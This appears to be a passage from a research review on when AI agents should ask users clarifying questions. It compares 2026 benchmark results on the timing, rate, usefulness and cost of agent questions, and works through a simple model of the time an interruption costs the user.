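On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it after 70% of the work was no better than never learning it. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action. Learning a missing input lost its value more gradually. But the samples are small. The drop from 78% to 50% is from 14 successes to 9, out of 18 combinations of model and task.

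According to the paper's abstract, agents that receive information after the midpoint do worse than if they had never asked. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since agents did much better with the missing goal or input than without it, even when it arrived at the 90% mark. Some of these repairs took a single action when the instructions were complete, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would hide some of the effect of delay. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, and timing made little difference.

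So the case for asking about the goal immediately is good for short tool-based tasks and weaker elsewhere. But late answers do waste work. On the office tasks, the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in a run with complete instructions rose from zero to 22% as the answer came later. This share is an upper limit on the waste, because an agent can learn something useful while exploring.

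### What an agent can find out for itself

An agent can't ask all its questions at the start because some gaps become visible only once it begins work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

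This fits reasonably well with the results on timing. A missing goal is often apparent from the wording of the request, so the agent should ask about it before doing anything else. An ambiguous column name becomes apparent only when the agent opens the database, and an answer about a missing input seems to keep some of its value for longer.

Searching doesn't always remove the need to ask. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, and made some of the descriptions vague enough to fit several people, products or versions. On average, agents that guessed without much searching resolved 56.5% of these ambiguities, compared with 51.9% for agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed, and 93.4% for agents that searched and then asked.

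The agents chose when to ask, so these groups may have faced problems of different difficulty. The simulated user also replied with a clue written to separate the right candidate from the others. A fairer comparison reran the same questions with a reminder to look out for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Across ten models, the share of correct final answers rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 41% to 53%, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions and got slightly fewer final answers right. Even with the reminder, Gemini remained well below the 81% it scored on questions with no ambiguity.

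The agents were better at detecting false statements in a request than at detecting that two candidates fitted it. A false statement conflicts with what the search finds, but an agent that follows one plausible candidate may never find a contradiction. Pu and colleagues found something similar when they removed details from tasks. A vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than leaving the phrase out, because the agent treated it as identifying a particular file.

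Their benchmark also avoids one of the problems with VagueBench, which treats every deleted detail as a reason to ask. They ran agents on each shortened task to see whether the deletion mattered. Of 233 shortened office tasks, agents failed every attempt on 146, had mixed results on 54 and completed 15 reliably without the missing detail. The remaining 18 had turned into different tasks that made sense on their own. Agents often failed the original office tasks too, so some of the 146 failures probably had other causes.

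### How often agents ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* let agents ask questions at any point in 300 further sessions on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude halfway. Either point would be late for a question about the goal.

Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 only 3%. The researchers hypothesize that the quality of the questions matters more than their number. There are reasons to doubt this. The simulated user answered vague and precise questions alike, and the paper describes GPT-5.2's questions as more specific than Claude's. Claude also asked nothing in 77 of its 100 sessions, so some or all of its 11 successes may have come without a question. It may simply have been better at these tasks.

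Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on the same office benchmark and found much higher rates of asking: 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models ranked in the same order, but the choice of tasks and the agent's setup evidently have a large effect on the rates. The kind of work also matters, as Claude asked in only 11% of runs on software repairs.

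Trinh and colleagues tested newer models from early 2026. They kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking questions. To pass, an agent had to resolve every information gap. The table shows the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, both when the agent had complete information and when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model and task | Passed, complete information | Passed, had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that targeted a gap |
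|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, code | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, code | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

An agent can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most tasks, so the fall in the pass rate makes its questioning look worse than it is. Suppose an agent resolves each gap 61% of the time and a task has four independent gaps. It will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

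Anthropic has published data on real use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude stops to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic says that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The data cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a caption reproduced by MarketNews.

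These rates are per turn, while the benchmark rates are per session. If each turn were independent, a 16.4% chance per turn would produce at least one question in 83% of ten-turn sessions. The real agent may therefore ask about as readily as the models in some of the benchmarks. The data don't show how many of the questions were necessary. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and some of those users may not have minded which one it took.

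### Which questions help

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details matter most when an agent fixes software bugs. They removed different kinds of information from real bug reports, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They used Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among several factors, to estimate how strongly each kind was associated with success. Details of the error, such as the message or where the program crashed, ranked highest, followed by guidance on how to fix the bug. A description of the correct behaviour ranked lower. The estimates overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

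The researchers also conclude that people don't necessarily leave out the information that matters most, but this depends on figures that the paper reports inconsistently. In the text, 65% of the vague reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack details of the error, but a table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, the most useful kind of detail is also the one most often missing.

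A question helps only if the user can answer it. Someone reporting a bug can paste an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. By this test, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about information that was both missing and available. Real users might know more than they wrote in the report, or might have forgotten some of what they wrote.

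CLARITI is a small model trained to ask answerable questions about the details that matter most. In a comparison on 250 reports, CLARITI and GPT-5 each put their questions to a simulated user before another model began the repair.

| Who asks | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 0 | 41.6% |

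CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three bugs fixed, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. A user would answer about 21 of CLARITI's questions for each extra bug fixed, compared with about 39 of GPT-5's. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, CLARITI's success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than the rate with no questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the benefit of a question more directly. During training, they run the agent several times from the same point, sometimes making it ask a particular question and sometimes letting it carry on as it would have anyway:

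value of the question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

An agent that continues without asking can still ask later, so the formula measures what asking this question now would add. In one example, an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would teach the agent something about the user without helping it choose. Replacing the measured value with an estimate of how much the agent would learn made results worse in all six settings compared.

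Like a double-turn label, this value goes out of date as the agent improves. It can rise, but it can also fall if the agent gets better at working without a reply. When the researchers stopped updating the estimates during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points, though the study used only a small model and simulated users.

### How coding benchmarks score a question

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 750 short programming problems vague in three ways: by removing the goal, removing a condition, or replacing a technical term with an everyday one. Their benchmark records how many of the missing conditions an agent recovers and how many turns it takes:

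average turns = the sum of the turn numbers at which the agent recovered each condition / the number of conditions recovered

GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the conditions in an average of 1.5 turns, while Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% in 1.9. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns, often because it identified a second gap only after the user had explained the first.

Counting turns is a sensible way to count interruptions, since four questions in one message interrupt the user only once. But it ignores how long the message takes to answer, so an agent could score well by asking about everything in its first message. The average also leaves out conditions the agent never recovered. One agent recovered only 40% of the conditions but averaged 1.6 turns, so it looks almost as efficient as GPT5-Coder. A combined score corrects this omission by giving less credit for later answers and none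 for missing ones.

ClarEval gives little evidence on whether an agent should ask at all, because it instructs agents to ask and every task is vague. In one published example, the user wants a list of items organised by their "id". CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order, and the researchers count this as a failure because the model didn't ask about the order. The original request, to sort the list by id, doesn't give an order either, and most programmers would read it as ascending. As with Rochester, a good guess might have served the user better than a question.

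Trinh and colleagues penalise needless questions by combining two measures: the share of gaps that the agent resolved and the share of its questions that targeted a gap. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five scores only 14.5%. They also trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for a question that hits a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for one that doesn't, without basing these values on what anyone's time is worth. With these values, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, even before counting the extra reward for covering more of the gaps.

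### The price of an interruption

Pu and colleagues came closest to testing how the burden of asking questions should affect an agent. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and ran it 300 times with each one on incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks. The gain is how far the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met rose above 39.3%, the average when it couldn't ask.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain |
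|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The researchers don't measure how much time a question takes from the user, but their figures allow a rough estimate of when that time would matter. A gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs is about 50 more completed tasks, so the first 124 questions added about 0.40 of a task each. The next 62 added about 0.32 each, and the last 80 only about 0.09. If a completed task saves the user two hours, each of the last 80 questions saved about ten minutes. A user who loses two minutes to each interruption would want the agent to ask all 266 questions, while one who loses half an hour would want it to stop at 186.

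This treats a half-finished task as half as valuable as a finished one, which often overstates its value. The researchers also chose tasks with missing information, usually information that mattered. Many requests in ordinary work are clear enough, so an agent that asked as freely there would gain less from each question.

Task success therefore settles part of the dispute. When a detail is essential and the agent can't look it up, guessing usually fails, and a brief question is almost always worth the user's time. For less important details, a higher success rate doesn't show that asking was right, because it doesn't account for that time. Whether one extra bug fix is worth 21 answers from the user depends on the bug and on how long the answers take. Even CLEAT's agent asks whenever it predicts any gain, so a tiny improvement justifies a question unless the benchmark penalizes asking.

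In the ask-or-answer rule, long tasks raise both the harm of a wrong guess and the cost of a question. But an agent can reduce that cost by asking and then continuing on its best guess while it waits. Suppose that a task takes T hours, the user replies after D hours, and the guess is right with probability p. If the user notices a wrong result at the end and the agent has to start again, the expected times are:

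- stop and wait for the reply: T + D
- guess without asking: T + (1 − p)T
- ask and keep working: T + (1 − p)D

Suppose a task takes two hours, the user replies after one hour, and the agent's guess is right 80% of the time. Asking and waiting takes 3 hours, guessing without asking averages 2.4 hours, and asking while working on the guess averages 2.2 hours. On average, asking while working is always faster than waiting, and it is faster than guessing if the reply arrives before the task would have finished. It still takes up the user's attention, and it is unsuitable for steps that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

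The calculation also assumes that the agent can fully discard its first guess when the user replies. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 30% of the way through recovered only about a quarter of what they had lost by not knowing it from the start. An agent that keeps working while it waits may therefore need to start over from the original request once the user replies, instead of trying to repair its earlier work.
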